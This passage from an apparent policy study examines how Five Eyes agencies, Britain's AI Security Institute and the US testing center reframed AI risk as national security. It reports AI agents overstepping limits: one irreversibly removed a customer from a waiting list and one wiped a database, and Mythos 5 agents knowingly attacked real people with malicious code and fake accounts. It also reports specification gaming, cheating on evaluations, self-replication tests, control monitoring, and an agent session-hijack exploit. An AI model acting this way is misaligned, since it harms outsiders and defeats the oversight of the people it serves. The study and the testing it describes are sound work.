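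The document even cites broader work, including NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide that also deals with harmful bias, and an accountability framework from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. It uses both only for security purposes, such as documenting threats and watching for compromise, but readers could follow the references.

The omissions alone are weak evidence that AI has become a security matter. They would be stronger evidence if organizations came to treat the checklist as a complete account of responsible AI, or if civilian guidance on other harms disappeared while this series continued. Executive Order 14409 does give the NSA's director the power to decide which models exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability, but that power comes from the president, not from the manuals.

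### From attackers to misbehaving agents

The 2026 guidance on agents covers more than attackers. The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), covers threats to agents and also "risks arising from agentic AI behaviour". The document is 30 pages long and makes more than 100 recommendations, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. The guidance sorts the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design or configuration, unexpected behavior, the structure of connected systems, and unclear accountability.

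The behavior group includes *specification gaming*, in which a system satisfies the wording of an instruction while defeating its purpose. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* quotes the guidance's example of an agent told to maximize a computer system's uptime. The agent might turn off security updates because they require a restart, leaving the system open to attack even though no attacker was involved. The guidance also warns that agents may deceive people or develop abilities that their designers did not foresee.

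The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) has since applied this guidance to an actual incident. In a notice of August 11, 2026, it described an AI agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it. The agency called the incident an example of goal misalignment. It was a safety failure in Lin and colleagues' terms, but a signals intelligence agency was now explaining it to the public.

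This counts against the prediction that security agencies would narrow the risks under study, because here they took on more of them. But they treated the new risks as ordinary security problems. The guidance advises organizations to fit agents into their existing security model, restrict what agents can reach and use them only for low-risk tasks, and none of its five groups of risks is about discrimination or jobs. Bigo's account of professionals who apply their expertise to new targets would explain this, but there is a simpler possibility, that agents had begun to cause damage and computer security staff had to clean it up. ITPro mentions an agent that wiped a startup's production database in nine seconds. Much of the advice, such as giving an agent as few privileges as possible, would limit the harm whether a hacker or the agent itself caused it.

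On June 22, 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies also publicly warned about frontier models, saying that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years". Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) called the statement unprecedented, and Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026) reported that the officials wanted urgent action. The warning comes closer to a securitizing speech act than anything in the manuals, though the officials called for preparation against attacks and did not demand emergency powers. It also came after more than two years of joint guidance, so it cannot explain why the agencies had taken up AI.

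### Who uses the guidance

The evidence that the guidance circulates is better than the evidence that anyone follows it. Health-ISAC, a group through which health organizations share information about threats, sent its members a notice of the April 2024 document the day after its release. The notice, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), advised those who used AI to become familiar with the document. The British cyber center has also publicized the guidance on agents. In advice that New Business republished, it refers readers to the full document and tells them to plan for agents' failures, misuse and "loss of control".

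Lawyers have begun to discuss what happens to companies that ignore such advice. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, told organizations to expect growing demands for compliance and to keep records of how they reduce risk, probably because a court or regulator may ask after a breach why a company disregarded a public warning from six government agencies. Voluntary guidance can thus gain force without any new rule. But the note is a forecast, and law firms have a financial interest in such predictions because they sell help with compliance.

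The strongest evidence of adoption would be a contract, technical standard or regulation that requires organizations to follow the guidance. Neither the NSA's 2024 announcement nor CISA's 2026 announcement mentions one. Such a requirement is most likely for national security systems, because the NSA is the federal manager for their security and most of their suppliers already depend on Pentagon contracts. The April 2024 document advises organizations to consider security requirements when they write contracts for AI products, but adoption may be hard to trace even in national security systems because a buyer could copy the document's controls into a contract without citing it.

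## Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Unlike the NSA's AI Security Center, which was part of a security agency from the start, Britain's institute began as a civilian body in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It worked on AI "safety" for 15 months before a minister changed the word in its name to "security". It published plans and results before and after the change, so outsiders can check whether its work changed too.

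### The announcement in Munich

Peter Kyle announced the new name on February 14, 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. Three days earlier, at the end of an AI summit in Paris, Britain and the United States had refused to sign a declaration in favor of "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* treated the refusal as the first sign of a new British policy.

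The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would study AI-assisted crime with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, starting with images of child sexual abuse. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, would help assess what frontier models can do in sensitive areas of science. The institute would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre and what the government called the national security community.

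Officials presented all this as continuity. In the press release that accompanied the speech, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change" and in the same sentence promised a "renewed focus". Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who has chaired the institute since its launch, said its focus had been on security "from the start". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) said in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

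The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the social effects of data and AI, did not accept this. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes its associate director, Michael Birtwhistle. He agreed that governments must deal with national security risks and praised the work on crime. But he was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from the institute's scope, and he said that somebody still had to study how AI affects inequality, jobs and the environment. He added that the government had earlier promised to tackle a range of such harms through the same institute.

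Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the American research institute AI Now, saw the partnership with the defense laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI. She warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear such systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. Her concern had some basis, since the press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore the use of AI in public services, although a separate government unit had negotiated it.

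Birtwhistle's objection is easier to check than Khlaaf's because it concerns which subjects the institute studies. Outsiders would need to see evaluations of military systems to check Khlaaf's, and the institute's public posts include none.

### How far security was the focus from the start

The founding document contradicts Hogarth, at least as a statement of what the government intended. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope" and named four areas for early tests:

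- dual-use capabilities, meaning those that could help people commit cybercrime or make weapons
- societal impacts, including privacy harms, "biased outputs and reasoning" and systemic discrimination
- the safety and security of the systems themselves, including how easily users can get around their safeguards
- loss of control, such as a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

Early hiring followed this plan. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would join as a research director to lead its work on societal impacts. But when the UK government introduced the institute in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the new body also took over its predecessor's advisory board, which already included national security figures.

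Hogarth's claim fits better with what the institute later published. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of its posts, has 25 entries between February 2024 and the renaming, and none of their titles or summaries mentions bias or discrimination. The first technical results, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, AI agents and safeguards. A post may contain work that its title and summary leave out. Still, the emphasis had apparently shifted at least nine months before Munich, while the Conservatives who founded the institute were still in office, so neither Kyle's speech nor the change of government could have started the shift.

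This is roughly what the Paris School would predict, because priorities changed before anyone announced the change. A more ordinary explanation is that the institute was too small to test for everything and may have begun with the harms that looked most severe. It had only just passed 30 technical researchers in May 2024.

### What changed in the research

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, is the fullest account of the institute's plans after the renaming. The table compares the agenda with the 2023 plan and with the titles and summaries of later posts.

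| Subject | Plan of November 2023 | Agenda of May 2025 | Later posts, to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Many, including tests of named models |
| Chemistry and biology | Yes | Yes, but with details withheld | Two on biological AI in October 2026 |
| Other crime | Hardly mentioned | Separate team | Fraud and child abuse imagery |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Not a research area | None |
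| Persuasion and manipulation | Yes | Yes | Several, including a study in *Science* |
| Jobs and the economy | Not a testing priority | Yes, as a risk to monitor | A pilot study of productivity at work |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, with teams on control and alignment | Many |
| Safeguards | Yes | Yes | Many |

The institute's work on bias is the clear loss. Kyle wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. He did not say in the letter that either would test frontier models before release, which is the institute's particular advantage. Suppose a new chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries than men with the same experience. In 2023 this would have been an obvious subject for the societal impacts team. The 2025 agenda includes research on whether career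 advice from AI helps or harms the people who seek it, but, as in the hospital example, nobody would see the fault without comparing the advice given to women and men.

Birtwhistle's wider fear, that the institute would drop social harms altogether, was mostly wrong. The agenda introduced a "societal resilience" program to monitor overreliance on AI, unreliable outputs that endanger health, and labor market changes that threaten economic stability. In February 2026 the institute published a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks. It has also studied whether chatbots misinform voters and whether a question's phrasing makes a model more likely to flatter the user.

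Research on loss of control grew. The institute built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet, for example by smuggling out its own weights while doing a legitimate job. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though it had no evidence of models trying this spontaneously. In February 2026 an alignment program run by the institute announced its first 60 grants, with total funding of £27 million. *Alignment*, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, was a safety subject long before security agencies took an interest in it.

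The new name may have affected the institute's methods more than the subjects it studies. Its control team assumes that a model inside an AI company might try to steal data or sabotage research, and tests whether monitoring would catch it. The team wants to learn from traditional security work against human threats. In effect, it treats the model like an untrustworthy employee, which makes a safety problem easier for security professionals to recognize. But the method suits the problem, and the institute was already writing about loss of control before the renaming.

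The criminal misuse team fits the Paris account more closely. With government partners, it wrote a set of requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling from an employer without alerting the auditors. It reworded the requests many times and put them to various models, and a second model graded each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial reply or substantial help. These tests are an instrument in Balzacq's sense. The institute acknowledged that the early tests used only text and single questions, and that they measured whether a model complied rather than whether its help would have worked.

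### Staff from GCHQ and elsewhere

In September 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became the institute's interim director, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* first reported. The institute also says that some of its policy, operations and strategy staff come from the national security community. This staffing is the strongest British evidence for the first of the five signs, that security staff take over the work.

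Beaumont's old job title makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Researchers from universities and AI companies kept the scientific leadership. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Summerfield had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Beaumont's tenure was also short. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the directors by November 30, 2026, when the institute published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The public record also does not show that the research changed direction when Beaumont arrived.

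The institute's partnerships may matter more than any single appointment, because they affect what it studies. The agenda says that the institute works with cyber experts at GCHQ's public arm to identify attacks that could cause serious harm, and then works out which abilities a model would need to carry them out. National security partners are also among the main readers of its findings. But security officials are not the only influence on what it measures, since it planned to develop its societal resilience work with experts inside and outside government.

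### Publication after the renaming

The institute published more often after it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which suggests that security institutions don't have to go silent. It put out about 70 posts in the next 20 months, or more than three a month, compared with 25 in the previous year, or about two a month. From the end of 2024 until November 2025, no title or summary named a model that the institute had tested, which looked like silence, but in 2026 it published evaluations of several named models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

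The most detailed example came on December 1, 2026. The institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its defenses. The AI models tested on it had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the network's research section, and the institute had not planted a route for them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

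The institute also published reasons to discount the result. It had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A misconfigured router had also let the models reach protected systems more easily than the designers intended. The cyber center published a companion post that urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments but cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization. The institute disclosed both the result and the router error even though part of an intelligence agency was involved.

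The institute has been just as open about a failure in its own testing. In August 2026 it found that AI agents in a routine cyber test had acted against real people and organizations. In the worst case, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an outside project and created fake accounts to pressure a person into approving it. The researchers later gave the model a summary of its actions up to that point, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. It would agree that the attack was harmful and then carry it out. Although the institute now has "security" in its name, this was an alignment study.

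The institute acknowledges in its agenda that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives "due to the sensitivity of our work", and outsiders cannot know how much it holds back. Some secrecy was planned from the beginning, since the 2023 paper argued that only governments could run tests that depended on very sensitive knowledge. In Munich, Kyle had said that Britain could not publicly discuss its results from testing models "wherever they come from" but would share them with allies. The institute has since published findings on several Chinese models, including a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI, the American testing center.

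A supporter of the Paris School could reply that publishing a cyberattack test spreads the idea of AI as a threat even better than classifying the test would. That is plausible, but if secrecy and openness both count as signs of securitization, neither is a useful test. It is fairer to count only secrecy, which Britain mostly lacks. But Britain's openness depends on others. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to demand access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their reviews, and access took 17 days to resume.

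### A speech, but no emergency

The renaming fits the Paris School's account poorly because a minister announced it in a speech. Critics could respond at once, without having to discover the change in a database or a job advertisement. In the published text, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle also named the British people, "their way of life", and the country's sovereignty and stability as things to protect. He said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs".

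But the speech did not meet the Copenhagen School's strict test for securitization, because Kyle asked for no exceptional powers. He rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", spent much of his time on economic growth, and assured companies that the institute's tests were no barrier to selling their products. He announced a new team, some partnerships and a change of name. By Floyd's looser test, this was still securitization. Industrial policy also explains part of it, since Kyle argued that businesses would adopt AI only if they could trust it.

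The speech most plausibly confirmed a change already under way and made one part of it official. The institute had been publishing mainly on misuse, safeguards and control for months. By publicly ruling out work on bias, Kyle turned what might have been temporary priorities into a limit on the institute's remit, which a later director would find harder to ignore. This combination of speech and routine is close to what Bourbeau describes, with the routine coming first.

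On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave a far more dramatic speech, telling a parliamentary committee that AI systems might soon build their successors with little or no human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* called this "a dangerous tipping point". He relied on the institute's advice. In a letter, the institute told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It had also shown him the Zero Energy results before he spoke, as the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported. Three years of testing had thus given him the evidence for something close to a securitizing speech act. Yet he wanted other countries to sign an agreement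 about "AI safety", and he asked AI companies to cooperate with the institute rather than announcing powers to compel them.

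## The US testing center and its classified work with AI companies

America's counterpart to the British institute is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It also began as an AI Safety Institute, dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, and had a third name by November 2026. Unlike in Britain, no official put "security" in the name, and the cabinet secretary who removed "safety" complained that national security had become an excuse for regulation. The center's work still shifted toward national security, and much of that shift happened before he took office.

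### The AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration set up the institute after the president's 2023 executive order on AI to "advance the science of AI safety" and develop tests and guidelines, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The same release, dated August 29, 2024, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the institute access to their major new models before and after release. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could have stopped cooperating without penalty.

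The agreements covered "a range of risk areas", but the tests the institute published were narrower. In late 2024 it reported with the British institute on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. Both reports covered biology, hacking and software development, and neither covered bias. The British institute had narrowed its published work in the same way before its own name changed. But the two institutes ran these tests together, so the American reports aren't independent evidence of a trend.

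### A security mandate under Biden

The national security memorandum of October 2024 divided the testing of AI models by type of threat. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, the NSA would handle cyber threats, the Energy Department nuclear and radiological ones, and the Department of Homeland Security chemical and biological ones. The AI Safety Institute would arrange voluntary pre-release tests with companies, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", roughly a model's ability to act without human direction. FedScoop reported that the institute had to seek tests of at least two frontier models.

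The institute's own tests were to be unclassified, according to a summary by the American Institute of Physics. The civilian institute would therefore deal with the companies, while other agencies would contribute most of the classified knowledge. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, noted that the memorandum strengthened the institute's links with the intelligence agencies and the Defense and Energy departments. But the memorandum also required the institute to write guidance on the use of AI to harass or impersonate people, which is usually a matter for the police or the civil courts. The White House issued the memorandum with a classified annex.

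Divyansh Kaushik, a vice president at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, told FedScoop that the memorandum took "a very, very broad view of national security", extending even to the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research. He thought this reflected how the definition had changed over a decade. If he is right, officials brought some civilian work under national security by widening the category, though the work had not changed.

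A month later the institute formed the TRAINS Taskforce, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members included the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, CISA and the National Institutes of Health. No agency responsible for employment or civil rights was among them. The members were to develop new tests, assess risks together and take part in *red-teaming*, in which testers act as attackers. The subjects ranged from nuclear and biological security to critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

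The taskforce looks much like the field Bigo describes, since each agency brings its own expertise and all of them work from a common list of dangers. One difference is that a civilian body chaired it. NIST kept the relationship with the companies and invited the security agencies in, whereas in the earlier example of the intelligence agency's AI desk, the energy ministry gradually lost the power to decide without the desk.

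The strongest language about security also dates from this period, when Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, called safe and trustworthy AI "a public safety and national security imperative" in the institute's announcement of the taskforce. Her statement does not meet the Copenhagen School's strict test, because she did not ask for exceptional powers. But she named national security as a reason for testing AI while the institute still had "safety" in its name.

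### CAISI and "the guise of national security"

On May 29, 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the Trump administration's planned name for the institute and described a draft press release that left its responsibilities largely unchanged. Five days later Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Officials had apparently been willing to keep the word "safety" the week before, so it is hard to read much into its removal.

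Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as MeriTalk reported, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This is nearly the opposite of a securitizing speech act, because Lutnick was saying that others had invoked security too readily, a complaint Wæver might have recognized.

Despite this complaint, Lutnick also said that the center would make sure AI systems met national security standards. Carvao (2025), a commentator at Harvard's Kennedy School, found his language "somewhat contradictory". The two positions are easier to reconcile if Lutnick objected to binding rules for American companies rather than to security testing itself. He had said at an awards ceremony on May 27 that people wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" and that "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety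 Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

The mandate he announced centered on security. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would compare American systems with those of adversaries, and check the adversaries' systems for backdoors and "malign foreign influence." It would also pursue industrial policy by defending American companies against burdensome foreign regulation and working for American dominance of international standards.

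SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy, reported that the new mandate made the center industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Biden's memorandum had already given the institute the same role. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from an advocacy group, described the change as the continuation of the institute's "core mission" under a new name.

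System autonomy also disappeared from the list of example risks, as did guidance on harassment and impersonation. The word "demonstrable" may exclude dangers that nobody has yet observed, which are the subject of much of the research on loss of control. But staff have kept some of this work going. Their research blog includes a post on how AI agents cheat on evaluations, a typical safety problem.

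The Commerce Department's justification for this work changed sharply in June 2025, but the tests, the taskforce and the cooperation with companies continued. Bigo's study of border control had no such case, since its officials gave the same justification but worked in different ways. The continuity at Commerce favors the Paris School's view that routines matter more than speeches. It also counts against party politics as the main explanation, because the new administration changed the name and the rhetoric but kept the arrangements it inherited.

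The clearest example of the staff's work under the second name involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two new security flaws in the product. An attacker could have combined them to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The center's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. In Lin and colleagues' terms this was security work because it assumed a hostile attacker, but it was also useful to ordinary customers.

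### The consortium loses "safety" too

NIST also runs a consortium of companies, universities and other organizations that advise it on how to measure AI. It began in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with about 200 members, and later grew to about 280. On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST said the new name would reflect "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption (quoted in The National, *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name*, 2026).

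The change to the NIST AI consortium had little to do with national security. It followed a recommendation in the president's AI Action Plan that the consortium help develop measurement methods that would promote AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six new task groups. One deals with chemical and biological security, and the other five cover testing, risks and impacts, measurement science, documentation, and the "bias and limitations" of generative tools.

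Bias therefore still has a place at NIST, at least on paper, whereas the British government publicly excluded it from its institute's remit. The American government may be dividing the subjects, with national security going to the center and broader questions to the consortium. If so, the third of the five signs, a narrowing of the risks under study, would fit the center better than NIST as a whole. How much the bias group will matter is hard to judge, because the agency has not published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments. It did not publish them when the consortium had "safety" in its name either, so an agency can withhold information from the public without classifying it.

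### From CAISI to CAISSI

By October 12, 2026, the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Executive Order 14434 of September 29, which made "Super Intelligence" the official term, probably prompted the change. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, NIST said it was changing its wording "as directed". The new name also puts innovation ahead of standards, which replacing "AI" with "SI" would not have required.

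The order justifies the new term by citing the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities." Its full text, published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, does not mention a threat. The newspaper said the purpose was to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. As with the consortium, the official language had become more promotional.

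NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as it stood in late November 2026, lists the same duties as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center still leads unclassified evaluations and works with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. It is harder to tell what its staff have done under the third name, because in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments.

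### Burns, Fall and Raman

The center's leadership was less stable than its mandate. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became its head. Transformer reported that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, had worked at the Energy Department during Trump's first term. Fall resigned after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Arvind Raman, who heads NIST and is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director.

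In November the center still had no permanent director, and the White House had asked the center's officials to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If security professionals took over the center, they didn't do it through its leadership. None of the three men came to the job from an intelligence agency, and Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was still head of AI safety in mid-2026.

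Fall's tenure also shows the limits of the center's influence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Officials had reportedly briefed Fall on what the technology could do, and his staff seem to have tested a model days before it went offline. Transformer concluded that these evaluations made little difference and that the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff and the treasury secretary. The Paris School focuses on experts and their routines, so it explains less well a decision that political appointees apparently made with little attention to experts.

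### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, never uses the word "safety", which appeared throughout the 2024 announcement. Like the earlier agreements, the new ones allow testing before and after a model's release. They also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. The Commerce Department removed the details from its website the same month, without explanation.

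CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of advanced models that companies had not released. The figure suggests that testing had become routine, but it apparently combines tests from before and after release. CAISI did not say in the announcement how many tests were classified, which models they covered or whether any delayed a product. The significance of the total also depends on how thorough the tests were and how many covered unreleased models.

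### Nuclear testing before the mandate

Nuclear weapons are the best-established subject of classified AI testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, leads this work. Under the 2024 memorandum, it has to evaluate frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk on the government's behalf, according to the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*. The memorandum also required the department to report to the president on these risks every year.

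Anthropic had begun working with the NNSA in April 2024, six months before the memorandum. The agency's experts tested the company's Claude models in a classified environment to see whether they would reveal sensitive nuclear information. The memorandum therefore formalized work that one company and one agency were already doing, much as the French law of 1992 recognized an existing practice of detention. This sequence fits the idea that AI became a security matter through agency routine. But the NNSA also had an obvious reason to get involved, since it is one of the few organizations that can judge whether a chatbot's answer about a warhead is correct.

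### The steps of a classified test

First, a company gives the government access to a model. NIST says that developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. If an ordinary chatbot refuses to explain how to enrich uranium, evaluators learn that its safeguards worked, but not whether the model could explain it. A hostile government that stole the model's weights could retrain it to stop refusing, so evaluators need to see what it can do without safeguards. They can test the safeguards separately.

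The government then has to find evaluators with the right clearance and a need to know. For a nuclear test they would probably come from the NNSA or a weapons laboratory, and for a hacking test from the NSA. Most employees of an AI company have neither the clearance nor the need to know, so the people who built the model may not be able to watch the test.

The evaluators also need a secure place to question the models. If one of them typed classified information into the public version of a chatbot, it would pass through the company's servers, and uncleared staff might read it. To avoid this, evaluators can use a classified environment, a set of computers that officials have approved for secret material, usually in a guarded building and isolated from the public internet. The model may have to be moved into this environment, and the R Street Institute, a think tank, notes that the memorandum's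 nuclear provisions included the secure transfer of models. The company also needs to protect the model's weights, which are valuable secrets.

Suppose an evaluator asks how to solve a particular problem in weapon design, and the model gives five steps. Four are in university textbooks, but the fifth has never appeared in print and could be either nonsense or something the government has kept secret for decades. A physics professor without a clearance couldn't tell which, but the evaluator can. Her grade is also secret, because anyone who learned that the fifth step was correct would have learned part of the design. The questions can be sensitive too, since a list of them would show which problems the government considers difficult.

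This is a good reason for secrecy in nuclear tests, but it applies less well to other subjects. The British institute published the results of its Zero Energy cyber test, including the flaw in the test's design. A hacking test needs secrets mainly when it involves software flaws that an agency has not disclosed, or methods learned by spying on foreign hackers. Even then, the agency could often publish a score while withholding the questions.

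Testing whether a model can help make a dangerous pathogen may resemble work on a weapon. The 2024 memorandum gave the Energy and Homeland Security departments and the AI Safety Institute 210 days to plan future classified biological tests. According to the Center for Health Security (2024) at Johns Hopkins University, the plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would misconstrue the tests as "offensive capability development". Secrecy makes this misunderstanding more likely because other governments cannot see what the scientists are doing.

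After the test, the evaluators have to tell the developer enough to fix any problem without revealing the secret behind it. In the nuclear partnership, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations into categories, so its engineers could block dangerous requests without learning how to build a bomb. In August 2025 the company said the classifier had been 96% accurate in early tests. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent involved no such secrets, so CAISI could explain them directly.

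The public learns about the test last, if at all. When developers release a new model, they usually publish a *system card*, their own report on its abilities, risks and testing. They cannot include classified findings, and their agreements with the government may restrict what else they say. A reader might learn that federal experts tested a model for nuclear risk, but not what they asked it or how it scored.

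Recent system cards show even less of the American center's work. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found but none that CAISI found, according to Transformer. The American center is smaller and may have found fewer weaknesses, or its findings may have been too sensitive to publish. Classification alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the British institute also works with an intelligence agency and companies still publish some of its results.

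### What the government and the companies gain

The government learns what a model can do before criminals and foreign states get hold of it. If a test shows that the model can break into a common type of industrial controller, CISA could warn utilities before the release. The NSA and the national laboratories also get early experience with technology they may want to use themselves. That experience may be almost as valuable as the test results for agencies that cannot match the salaries at AI companies.

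The companies get advice they cannot buy, because no private consultant can lawfully share classified knowledge of warhead design with them, and few could match the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers. They also deal with one office instead of a dozen, and they can tell customers that the government has tested their products. Voluntary testing may help them avoid compulsory rules, which is roughly what Lutnick offered when he ruled out regulation. The main drawbacks are delay and the risk that someone leaks or steals the model during the test.

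The exchange is uneven because the center depends on the companies' goodwill. They can ignore its findings, and the center has some reason not to embarrass them because it could lose its access. The center's standing within the government is also insecure. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director, not the center, decides which models exceed the classified threshold for cyber capability.

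## Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA the threshold decision

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It directs federal agencies to test how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and invites developers to show the government their most capable models early. CAISI already had testing agreements with five developers, but the order gives the central decision to the director of the NSA.

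### Claude Mythos Preview and the quarrel over the draft

White House officials were influencing who could have a commercial AI model weeks before any order existed. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public for fear of misuse, according to NTD's *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI*. The model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. Anthropic shared it with a few large technology and Wall Street companies and wanted to add several dozen more organizations. Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) reported that White House officials rejected that plan on security grounds while trying to get the model to more federal agencies. The NSA was already using it.

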